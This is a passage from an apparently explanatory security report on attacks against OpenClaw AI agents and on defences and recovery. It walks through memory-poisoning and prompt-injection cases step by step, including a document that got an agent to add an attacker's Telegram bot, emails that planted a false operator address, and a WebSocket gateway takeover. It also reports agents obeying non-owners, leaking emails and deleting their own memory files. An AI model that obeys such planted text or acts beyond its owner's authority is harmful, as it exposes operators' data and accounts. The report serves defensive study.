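| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
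| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models but produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, though only one of those gaps is large. For Llama, the collections were almost the same size, with 1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer. For Qwen, PISmith found 7,132 attacks against RL-Hammer's 4,282, but its collection did much worse with one training method and slightly better with the other. Zorz (2026) also points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them.

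The results show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they don't show that it usually makes the defence worse. He and colleagues think the problem is repetition. An attack tool that finds a successful trick can keep rewording it, so the model is trained on thousands of examples of only a few strategies.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new strategies. It collected 8,299 attacks for Qwen, more than either of the other tools, and produced the strongest defence in all four setups. This fits their explanation, because the largest collection did best when it was also more varied, although its size may have helped too.

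PIPETTE trains the agent to check whether a tool result is trying to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. After training, automated searches for successful attacks, each with about 250 attempts, succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks for any of the three models. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 62%.

These results are excellent, but the people who built the defence also tested it, and many earlier defences looked this good until someone else attacked them. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

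### What a project can claim

Developers of a project like OpenClaw can make firm claims about string handling, because they can test whether the software removes a forged marker or a typed special token and say exactly which bypass that prevents. For rules, training and detectors, they can claim only a measured reduction in successful attacks, reported with the model, the type of attack, the number of attempts and the effect on ordinary tasks.

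Choosing a strong model often protects an agent better than adding a filter. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attacks succeeded in fewer scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no defence than against Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defence except PIGuard. GPT-5 Mini is one of OpenAI's smaller models, so size alone is a poor guide to security. OpenClaw recommends the latest and best available model for any agent that can run tools, and considers small models acceptable for chat without tools when the input is trusted.

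Low attack success rates on small models can be misleading. The search that succeeded on 92.5% of tasks with GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on only 17.5% with an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. But Llama completed only 40% of ordinary tasks, so it may have failed to carry out the attackers' instructions rather than recognised them as hostile. Attacks may therefore succeed more often as small models get better at ordinary tasks.

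For the invoice agent, the evidence favours a strong remote model over a small local one, if the operator accepts sending the invoices to the model's provider. An operator who has to keep the invoices on the machine can still use OpenClaw's markers and token stripping. The stripping matters more with a local model, because local software may not strip the tokens itself. But a small local model is a poor choice for an agent that reads strangers' email and has a shell.

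## How an injected instruction survives in memory and schedules

Warnings and detectors apply to hostile text when it arrives. If the agent saves part of that text, later sessions load it from the operator's own files, without the markers that OpenClaw put around the original email.

In a persistent compromise, an attacker causes a change in something the agent stores and reuses, so the agent serves the attacker in later sessions without a new hostile message. An injection that leaves no such change ends with its session, because the next session starts from a new context.

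A hostile line in MEMORY.md is text, so it has no effect until a model reads and follows it. Ordinary malware can also last, but it is a program and runs whether or not a model reads anything. For example, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) described a skill that opened a remote shell, which could keep running after the agent had finished its task.

### What the agent loads again

An attacker can plant something in any of these places:

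| Stored item | When the agent uses it again | What an attacker could plant |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md and SOUL.md | Every session | A working rule or a change of personality |
| MEMORY.md and USER.md | Every session | A false fact or preference |
| Daily notes | A newly started chat, or a search by the model | A false note that may later reach MEMORY.md |
| Scheduled jobs | The set time | An instruction that runs with nobody watching |
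| Chat connections and allowlists | Whenever the gateway is running | A channel for direct commands |
| Skills and scripts | Any task that needs them | Instructions or code |

Daily notes have less reach than the standing files. According to OpenClaw, today's and yesterday's notes load automatically only when someone starts a new chat. But an optional background process called dreaming copies recurring facts from the notes into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory* says dreaming can also draw on transcripts of past sessions, after removing personal and sensitive content.

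Text saved to memory loses the mark of its origin because the model writes the note itself. Suppose the invoice agent reads the hostile invoice with the fake filing rule. The gateway puts warnings around the email, and the model refuses to send the ledger anywhere. The model then writes in the daily notes that the supplier wants copies sent to an outside accountant. The note contains only that sentence, without the warnings that surrounded the email. If the sentence later ends up in MEMORY.md, the software loads it alongside the operator's own rules.

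### A document that opened a chat channel

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* (online by early February 2026) shows how one document can give an attacker lasting control. The researchers ran OpenClaw on GPT-5.2 and connected it to a company's Slack and Google Workspace accounts. They had it process a document with an injection below normal business text. While doing so, the agent also added a Telegram bot to its own configuration as a new chat connection. The researchers controlled the bot, and their account was on its allowlist.

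From then on they could message the agent as if they were its operator. They had it find files on the machine, upload them and delete them.

They then used this channel to create a scheduled task in Windows that rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes with an instruction to fetch further orders from their server. Windows, rather than OpenClaw, ran the task, so it would keep running even if the operator found and removed the Telegram connection. Finally, the researchers had the agent install a conventional remote-control program, after which they no longer needed the model.

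Zenity Labs gives no success rate and withholds the wording of the injection, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work. OpenClaw has also changed since then, and its guard against configuration changes by the model may now block the first step. However, an agent with an unrestricted shell on the host could still create the scheduled task.

### A refused instruction that the agent remembered

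An injection can leave something behind even when the model refuses it. *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, published by the security company IronCore Labs in August 2026, gives evidence of this. In it, Walsh describes sending hostile emails to an OpenClaw agent that ran on GPT-5.4 and summarised new mail every hour. The agent resisted all his direct attacks and often warned the operator that an email looked like an injection.

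But the agent also took notes on what it had read, and dozens of lines from the hostile emails ended up in the daily notes. Some were phrased as open tasks or reminders of company policy, and none included the agent's own suspicions.

Walsh then sent emails over several days claiming that the attacker's address also belonged to the operator. He rarely needed more than four emails to establish a claim, and this time the hourly job copied the claim into MEMORY.md and USER.md after the third, without waiting for dreaming. The agent then accepted instructions from that address. One last email led it to change its mail script to forward all other new mail to the attacker, and to leave the attacker's messages out of its summaries.

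The note that made this possible contained a false claim but no command, so a filter looking for instructions would probably have missed it. As Walsh points out, a model cannot verify whether an address belongs to its operator.

A false note about the owner's habits can be just as useful to an attacker. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, UCSC-VLAA, a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, planted a note in MEMORY.md that the owner regularly issued refunds. When a user asked the agent in a new session to handle the usual refunds, it issued six, worth $867.97. But the researchers planted their notes through the user's own chat, which is easier than doing so by email.

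Walsh tested the attack alone and doesn't report how often it works. He also read the agent's logs to learn why his first commands had failed, which a real attacker couldn't do. Walsh played the operator as well, who received a summary of every hostile email and could have reacted, but he deleted the emails because the agent seemed to have dealt with them. He expects the method to work on other agents with memory, including Hermes Agent, but hasn't tested them.

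### Storing a note and acting on it

An attack on memory succeeds only if the agent stores the hostile note and a later session acts on it. Three studies from 2026 measured these two steps separately.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, gave agents quiz questions with a hidden request to remember a rule, such as inviting an extra guest to future calendar events. In a new session, they asked the agents to do an ordinary task that the rule covered. Across three models, OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. The rule later made the agent leak information in 55.5% of trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code.

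If the second rate covers only sessions with the rule already in memory, multiplying the averages gives a rough success rate for the whole attack of 41% on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code. Claude Code was therefore probably more vulnerable overall, even though it stored fewer rules.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed hostile rules in business files that the agent imported. One rule, for example, named a different payee for future expense summaries. Each combination of program and model faced 576 indirect attempts. The agents stored the rule in 75–92% of attempts, and then followed it in 59–76% of the cases where they had stored it. Both steps succeeded in 49–63% of all attempts.

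The storage rates are high partly because the user had asked the agent to adopt the conventions in the file. The test could also prompt the agent a second time if it didn't save the rule. In smaller tests without the second prompt, OpenClaw with GPT-5 stored 60% of rules relevant to the task and 30% of less relevant ones.

GPT-5 is an old model, but Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, which had done well in Anthropic's own injection tests. They showed it a product page with an image containing an instruction to remember to rank one seller first. The model stored the instruction in 52.5% of cases and later ranked that seller first in 40% of all cases, compared with 2.5% when the image contained no instruction. Favouring a seller is milder than leaking a file, which may explain why the model complied so often.

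In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate attacks. Their benchmark has 150 cases in which a web page or file contains an attack meant to poison the agent's stored files, and another 150 that start with a file already poisoned. OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 65.7% of the first group and carried out the harmful action in 69.2% of the second, averaged over four models.

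These rates are probably too high, because the researchers kept only cases that had worked in a trial on OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On that combination, 20.1% of the storage attacks and 46.1% of the later-effect attacks they originally generated worked, compared with 81.3% and 90.7% of those in the finished benchmark. Some of the rejected cases were faulty rather than too weak, so a fair rate would lie in between.

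The table compares programs running the same model. Each percentage in the last column covers sessions that began with the hostile content already stored.

| Model | Agent program | Study | Stores the note | Later acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenClaw | Li and colleagues | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | Li and colleagues | 26.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ZeroClaw | Li and colleagues | 18.7% | 30.0% |
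| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SeClaw | Li and colleagues | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | Li and colleagues | 81.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | Huang and colleagues | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | Huang and colleagues | 69.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | OpenClaw | Wang and colleagues | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Code | Wang and colleagues | 91.7% | 62.5% |

### Why the program matters as well as the model

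ZeroClaw and SeClaw are agent programs designed with security in mind, and with Sonnet 4.5 both stored far fewer hostile notes than OpenClaw. The added security lowered SeClaw's completion rate for ordinary tasks in the storage tests to 50%, compared with 76% for OpenClaw. ZeroClaw completed 75%, almost as many as OpenClaw, but fell further behind in the tests that started with a poisoned file.

Li and colleagues found that with GPT-5.4, ZeroClaw never stored a hostile rule in AGENTS.md, while OpenClaw did so in 70% of cases. But with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ZeroClaw stored one in 60% of cases. ZeroClaw therefore can't have an absolute block on writing to that file, and its protection seems to depend on how the model responds. The study doesn't isolate what makes ZeroClaw safer.

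The studies' results conflict, so they don't show whether OpenClaw or Claude Code is generally safer. Li and colleagues found Claude Code safer at both steps, but tested only its rule file and skills. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Code stored fewer notes than OpenClaw but acted on them more often, while Wang and colleagues found the reverse.

Part of the disagreement comes from how hostile text reached the agent. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, OpenClaw stored 99.4% of rules that arrived as plain text, 67.2% of those in PDFs and 54.5% of those in images. They suggest that plain text went straight into the agent's task, while PDFs and images usually needed a tool call, and that programs are more likely to label content from a tool call as untrusted. An email that OpenClaw has wrapped in warnings is probably closer to the PDF case.

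Wang and colleagues also carried memory over differently for OpenClaw and Claude Code. They copied selected memory files into a fresh OpenClaw workspace and turned off its memory search, but let Claude Code keep its stored state. This may explain some of the difference they found between the two agents.

Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents with 30 attacks that had to work within one session. On OpenAI's Codex, 23.3% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 65% of attempts to plant something in its stored files. On Claude Code, the rates were 16.7% and 26.7%. The samples are small and the cases differ, but the results fit Walsh's observation that an agent may save something it wouldn't act on immediately.

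Operators can't count on normal use to make a stored note lose its effect. Huang and colleagues had agents complete five harmless tasks before the one that the hostile rule covered. On OpenClaw, the calendar rule's success rate fell only from 90% to 86.7%, while the email rule's fell from 36.7% to 10%.

### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence to add is a written reminder, which is worth having before a compromise but won't repair one afterwards. Huang and colleagues told the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and to ask before following a stored rule that might disclose information. With calendar rules in PDFs, this reduced how often OpenClaw stored the rule from 53.3% to zero. With plain text, the rate only fell from 100% to 66.7%. If the rule was already in memory, the reminder only reduced the attack's success rate from 97.8% to 96.7%.

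Making files read-only is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. AGENTS.md and SOUL.md are good candidates. In tests by Li and colleagues, SOUL.md was the easiest file to poison on OpenClaw, and across programs a poisoned AGENTS.md was the most likely to cause harm later. The operator should also protect the agent's scripts and the instructions for scheduled jobs, since Walsh's attack ended with changes to both. But the operator then has to edit these files by hand whenever a rule changes.

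If the agent has a shell and runs under the account that owns a read-only file, it can usually make the file writable again, so the protection has to come from a separate user account or a sandbox. MEMORY.md also can't be read-only if the agent is supposed to learn.

If memory stays writable, the software can record where each note came from. A summary of a supplier's email would keep the label "untrusted", and dreaming could leave the summary out of MEMORY.md. OpenClaw records memory writes and can quarantine a file. But the record holds only the latest tracked write, so it can show a later session than the one that caused the quarantine. A label helps only if software enforces it or the model follows it. Walsh doubts that developers can exclude all untrusted material, because an agent that forgot every incoming document would lose much of its useful history.

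The operator can instead review changes to memory. Walsh recommends keeping the memory files under version control, which records each change, or holding new memories in a queue until the operator approves them. Review works well against false facts, because the operator knows which addresses and bank accounts are genuine. But it takes regular attention, since an agent that summarises mail every hour can write notes 24 times a day, and approving them unread gives no protection. Changes to payees, addresses, permissions and standing rules deserve the most care.

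A stricter rule bans memory writes in sessions that read untrusted content. The invoice agent could still file the invoice and add a row to the ledger through tools that do only that, but it couldn't write to MEMORY.md or the daily notes. This would have stopped Walsh's attack at the first step. To enforce the rule, the operator has to remove the shell and general file-writing tools from those sessions and keep their transcripts out of dreaming. The agent would then no longer learn anything from the mail by itself, so if a supplier changed its contact person, the operator would have to tell the agent in a separate chat. The rule also doesn't clean the ledger, so suppliers' text there can still reach the Friday run.

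Finally, the operator can regularly restore the standing files from a copy believed to be clean. This limits how long a planted note can last, but discards every legitimate note added since the copy was made. The copy may also be tainted, since Walsh spread his emails over several days and yesterday's backup could already contain the false address.

### Recovering after a suspected compromise

Deleting the hostile email removes only the original. In Walsh's test, its content remained in the session transcripts and daily notes, and the agent could copy it from there into long-term memory again. Cleaning the memory files wouldn't have been enough either, because the altered mail script would have kept forwarding the operator's mail. Deleting the email might also have destroyed the best evidence of when the attack began.

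The order of the work matters. An operator who restores SOUL.md while a task like Zenity's is running has a clean file for at most two minutes. A sensible sequence is:

1. Stop the gateway and disconnect the machine from the network. Save a copy of the transcripts, memory files, configuration and logs for the investigation.
2. From another device, revoke the keys and logins for mail, chat, the model provider and anything else the agent could reach. The attacker may have copied them, and a clean machine doesn't make a stolen key safe.
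3. Look for everything that could restore the attacker's access. This includes chat connections, allowlists, paired devices, skills, scripts, OpenClaw's scheduled jobs, the operating system's own scheduled tasks and any forwarding rules in the mail account.
4. If the agent could run commands outside a sandbox, reinstall the operating system. Zenity's researchers installed a remote-control program, and McCauley and colleagues' web page made the agent run a script, so checking the agent's own files may miss the worst of the damage.
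5. Find the first hostile message in the saved transcripts, and restore the memory files from a copy made before it. Without such a copy, start with empty files and re-enter the important facts by hand.
6. Keep the old transcripts and daily notes out of the new installation, or at least out of dreaming and the memory search. Then issue new keys and reconnect one service at a time.

Reinstalling is a lot of work when the operator only suspects a compromise. If the agent had no shell and could write only to its notes, the operator can reasonably skip that step, provided the logs support this. If the agent ran commands on the host with the operator's full permissions, the operator can't be as confident, because an attacker could have changed the logs too.

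### Attacks outside research

Zenity Labs and Walsh describe attacks on test installations, and the three studies used simulated accounts. None of them identifies anyone attacked by a criminal who planted a note through an email or document.

Li and colleagues write that persistent threats to such agents are already widespread in practice, but they give only two examples. One is ClawWorm, a research demonstration in which messages led OpenClaw agents to poison their own AGENTS.md. The other is malicious skills on ClawHub, which are real attacks but require someone to install them.

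Red Sky Alliance reports that researchers have seen malware copying OpenClaw's configuration and soul.md from infected machines. Copying these files plants nothing in the agent's memory, but a thief who has read them could write a more convincing injection.

A planted note could also go unnoticed for a long time. Wang and colleagues tested four combinations of program and model in full. On average, in 56% of the sessions with an indirectly planted rule in memory, the agent followed the rule, finished the operator's task and did nothing visibly odd. An operator who checked only that the expense summary was complete would have no reason to open the memory files.

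## Exposed gateways, strangers in chat and malicious skills

An attacker who controls the gateway can write to the memory files directly, without tricking the model into saving a note. An attacker who impersonates the operator in chat can ask the agent to change the files, and the operator approves a malicious skill by installing it. These attacks depend much less on the model misjudging a stranger's text, and most of the weaknesses behind them have known fixes.

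### How a web page reached a local gateway

By default, the gateway accepts connections only through the loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. But the operator's web browser runs on the same machine and executes code from the sites the operator visits.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw, which the company named ClawJacked, through which any website could take over an agent. Browsers normally apply the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data unless that site's server permits it. Luz's *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (2026) explains that browsers don't enforce this policy for WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The browser's connection request names the site the script came from, but the server has to check it.

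The attack had four steps:

1. The operator visits a malicious page while a password-protected gateway is running on the same laptop. A script on the page opens a WebSocket connection to the gateway's usual port.
2. The script identifies itself as OpenClaw's command-line program. The gateway checked the site of origin only for its web dashboard and chat widget, so it accepted the connection.
3. The script guesses the password. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute before a five-minute lockout, but it exempted local connections and didn't log their failures. Luz managed over 300 guesses a second, enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute.
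4. The script registers as a new device. The gateway would normally ask the operator to approve it, but it approved local devices automatically.

The attacker could then read past conversations, send the agent messages, add scheduled jobs, rewrite memory files and change the rules for approving commands. The gateway hid stored keys when it displayed its configuration, but the attacker could tell the agent to search the operator's Slack history for other keys. The attacker's messages came through the operator's own channel, so the model didn't have to mistake an outsider's text for a command.

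The exemptions made sense for the command-line program and the desktop app, which run on the operator's machine, but not everything that connects from that machine acts for the operator. A strong password would still have stopped the attack, since trying every combination of eight lowercase letters at 300 guesses a second takes about 22 years. The gateway can also use a long random token instead of a password. Chrome, Edge and most Firefox set-ups allowed the connection, while Safari blocked it from secure pages.

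The project released a fix in version 2026.2.25 on 26 February, less than 24 hours after Oasis Security reported the flaw.

Attackers could also exploit another flaw from that month, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, through a web page. According to MITRE (2026), the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, the user only had to click a crafted link. Within milliseconds, the attacker could connect to the local gateway, turn off the user's confirmations, leave the sandbox and run commands on the host. Confirmations and sandboxing are weak protection if an attacker who reaches the gateway can switch them off.

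Gateway flaws can also make prompt injection easier or more damaging. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a tool that let the model choose which gateway to connect to. If injected text made the model supply an attacker's address, the software would send the gateway's authentication token there. The Hacker News (2026) reports another flaw that let outsiders write to the logs of a publicly reachable gateway. The agent reads those logs when it troubleshoots, so an attacker could leave instructions in them. The project fixed that flaw in version 2026.2.13.

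### What the exposure scans counted

A gateway that listens on the public internet is easier to attack because an attacker doesn't have to lure the operator to a web page. Some operators expose the gateway to reach the agent remotely. Others may expose it unknowingly, because OpenClaw's container images listen on an exposed address by default. OpenClaw's *Security* tells operators to combine that setting with authentication.

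In January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels. MITRE says the researcher could read credentials for connected applications and could gain full control of an agent's container by prompting the agent through its chat interface.

Security companies then scanned the internet, and their totals differ partly because they counted different things. Censys searched for the title of the control panel's web page and found 21,639 instances on 31 January, according to its report *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026). Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that Bitsight found more than 30,000 over almost two weeks. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Its count later passed 135,000, as *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in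 latest vibe-coded disaster* reports.

*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a sharp fall since February, to 63,070 instances that answered a probe on 31 March. A total that grows over several days can include instances that have since gone offline, so the real fall may be smaller than the figures suggest.

These totals don't measure how many agents a stranger could command, since a reachable panel may still require a password. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as vulnerable to remote code execution, which would let an outsider run programs on them. The proportion is less clear, as Infosecurity Magazine calls 63% of the deployments vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%.

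Attackers look for these systems. Between 10 March and 13 April, a decoy server described by the SANS Internet Storm Center logged 52 requests related to OpenClaw and other AI tools.

### Pairing, allowlists and mention rules

Most strangers don't need to find the gateway's port, because they can message the agent in a chat app. OpenClaw's usual defence in private chats is pairing. When an unknown person writes, most channels reply with a code and don't pass the message to the model. The operator can then approve the sender. Operators can also add trusted people and groups to an allowlist in advance.

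Groups usually also have a mention rule, so the agent responds only to messages that mention it. This prevents accidental replies but adds little security, since anyone in the group can type the agent's name. A few workplace channels accept every member of the workspace by default.

An approved sender can use the agent's powers unless the operator sets further limits. The model may see a sender's name and treat a colleague more cautiously than the operator, but this caution depends only on the model's judgement of the text. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can also receive a request on one chat service and send a message on another. A colleague in Slack could ask the invoice agent to send a message from the operator's WhatsApp account, unless the operator has restricted the agent to the current service.

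An allowlist also has to identify people by something they can't change. Nextcloud Talk, for example, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can edit. OpenClaw used to match either one against its allowlist. If the operator had allowed "alice", any Nextcloud user could pass the check by changing their display name to "alice".

Telegram had a similar problem because one person can give up a username and another can claim it. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 published security advisories about this mistake in OpenClaw's connections to chat apps. Developers had written each connection separately and chosen the readable name over the permanent ID. For Telegram, an automated test even confirmed that usernames worked.

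The project fixed this by removing the code that matched names. For Telegram, it also added a repair command that looks up the usernames in an existing allowlist and replaces them with numeric IDs.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

Even with correct IDs at the gateway, the model can misjudge who is speaking. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with an email account, Discord access, persistent memory and an unrestricted shell. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

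The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners. The two Claude agents listed, created and transferred files for a researcher, even though this didn't benefit their owner. Another researcher told Ash, one of the Kimi agents, that he was short of time and accused it of breaching his privacy. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine.

Small changes in wording could get an agent to disclose information it had refused to share. The researchers planted a social security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the social security number, but when asked for the whole email, it returned everything unredacted.

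In the clearest identity failure, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier refusal and accepted the name. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files containing its memory and settings, took a new name and reassigned administrative access. After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash email its contacts a false accusation about a named person.

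In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The document was on a web page that the researcher could still edit, so he could change the rules later without touching the agent's files. He added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

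The agents resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of fake system commands and authority tags, and rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image. Jarvis wouldn't alter stored emails directly, even though it shared a disk with the mail server. When a researcher emailed the two Claude agents to say that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, both rejected the claim. But they checked it by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true.

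Shapira and colleagues looked for failures but didn't measure how often they happen. The most serious cases involved agents running Kimi K2.5, but the agents didn't all face the same tests, so the study can't show whether Claude would have done better. The study also put people with competing aims in contact with one agent, which is an unsupported setup, so the results matter most to teams that share an agent despite the lack of support.

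Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions. That would help, but it leaves the check to the model. Having the gateway compare IDs before the model sees the message is safer, and would have stopped the impostor if only the owner's ID was allowed. An ID check can't stop an approved colleague from asking for somebody else's email. Preventing that requires giving the colleague a separate agent without access to the mailbox.

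### Why a skill is both code and instructions

A skill's publisher can do harm through its scripts or through the instructions in SKILL.md. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill needs no conventional exploit to act through every account the agent is logged in to.

A skill called yahoofinance shows how an attacker can use a skill's text alone. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, its SKILL.md required a helper program to be installed first. The agent would pass this instruction on to the operator, who was likely to trust it. The Windows instructions led to an encrypted archive, and the Mac instructions led to a web page with a disguised command that downloaded malware. The skill had no finance functions. Its package contained nothing executable for a scanner to find, and because the operator ran the program personally, OpenClaw's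 controls on commands never applied.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Attackers used fake prerequisites in a campaign that the security company Koi named ClawHavoc. Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of them used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals information from Macs. Some of the skills posed as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets or summarising YouTube videos.

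Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could upload a skill to ClawHub, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The same article says that by 5 February researchers had traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Secure Blink reports that Steinberger responded by adding a feature that lets users report suspicious skills.

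Other audits found very different proportions. Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it examined in the first weeks, according to Unit 42. The company Straiker later found 71 malicious skills among 3,505, or 2%. Some of the 71 sent cryptocurrency to the attackers' wallets. The companies checked different sets of skills and may have defined "malicious" differently, so the lower figure doesn't prove that ClawHub became safer.

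Popularity and a good reputation are poor evidence that a skill is safe. In a demonstration described by MITRE, researchers exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make a harmful skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. The Hacker News reports that an attacker left comments on the pages of legitimate skills, telling users to run a command if the skill didn't work on their Mac. The command installed Atomic Stealer.

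Honest publishers can also put credentials at risk. In an audit by the company Snyk, cited in Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026), 283 of 3,984 skills exposed keys, tokens or passwords in the model's context.

### What Ox Security found

Ox Security detected more attacks through skills' instructions than through code that runs on installation when it examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components included agent skills, packages for two programming languages, and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a shared protocol.

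According to Infosecurity Magazine's description of the November report, 26% of the skills that Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description). None of the flagged skills ran code on installation or when a program loaded them, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out. These percentages are of flagged skills, not all skills. Ox sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

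Skills may still spread malware even if none run code on installation. Malware disguised as a prerequisite wouldn't show up in that category, because the operator or agent runs it later. The result suggests that a scanner built to watch installation would miss these skills.

### Scanning, signing, pinning and reading

Scanning skills takes little effort and catches known malware, so it is worth doing, but it works less well when the harmful part is outside the skill's files. The Hacker News reports that Trend Micro found a malicious skill that VirusTotal had labelled benign. Its SKILL.md sent the agent to a website for installation instructions, which contained the malicious command.

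A digital signature shows who published a package and that nobody has changed it since. Checking it would protect operators from altered copies, but a criminal can sign a malicious skill too, so signatures are useful mainly if the operator already has a reason to trust the publisher. In early 2026, Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw didn't check signatures or file hashes when installing skills.

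Pinning means staying on one version until the operator chooses to change it. This protects against a publisher who turns hostile or loses control of an account. It doesn't help if the first version is already malicious, as Ox found for 82% of MCP servers in the group it reported on. Pinning also delays security fixes. And if a skill reads its instructions from a web page, the publisher can change them without releasing a new version, as the researcher did with Ash's constitution.

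Reading a skill before installing it catches fake prerequisites better than scanning does, because the suspicious request is in plain language. An operator should reject a skill that requires an unrelated download, contains an encoded command, asks for wallet keys or gets its instructions from an outside page. Most operators can't properly review long scripts. Asking the agent to review a skill is risky if it still has its usual tools, because the model then reads any hostile text the skill contains.

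For simple tasks, writing a skill is often easier than vetting someone else's. The invoice agent may need only a paragraph about file names, folders and ledger columns, which the operator can write in a few minutes.

### Which weaknesses recur

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 OpenClaw advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the system they affected:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
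|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for running commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Suwansathit and colleagues blame much of the repetition on trust decisions being made separately in different parts of OpenClaw. They argue that one shared function for checking a sender's identity would have prevented all 13 display-name flaws.

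OpenClaw closes reports that demonstrate only prompt injection, so most of them would never become advisories. The small share for the model's context therefore doesn't show that prompt injection is rare or harmless. The skills row has a similar limitation, because a malicious upload to ClawHub isn't necessarily a flaw in OpenClaw's code.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page and 162 Reddit posts about concrete security concerns, selected from more than 25,000 posts from January to July. Of the 521 examples of weaknesses it identifies, 35.3% were access problems, such as exposed gateways and excessive permissions. Exposure of sensitive data accounted for 18.4% and injection for 16.7%, although "injection" here also includes ordinary failures to check input.

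Akhond and colleagues didn't test whether each reported weakness was exploitable, and some reports don't involve an attacker at all. One user described an agent that got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Still, access problems rank first on both Reddit and GitHub, and the gateway and chat channels together account for half of the advisories. The agreement among these sources is good evidence that operators should start with who can reach the agent and what it can do.

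Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 suggested fixes from Reddit comments. The most common was limiting the agent's access (27%), followed by isolating it (17%). Network restrictions made up only 10%. These percentages reflect how often users recommended each fix and don't measure its effectiveness.

### Fixes in order of effect

Nobody has measured these fixes against each other, so the order below is a judgement. The measures that remove the most access for the least effort come first.

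1. **Close the gateway to the internet.** Keep it on the loopback address, use a long random token and connect from elsewhere through an encrypted SSH tunnel. Check container installations in particular. This keeps remote scanners away even from flaws that nobody has discovered yet.
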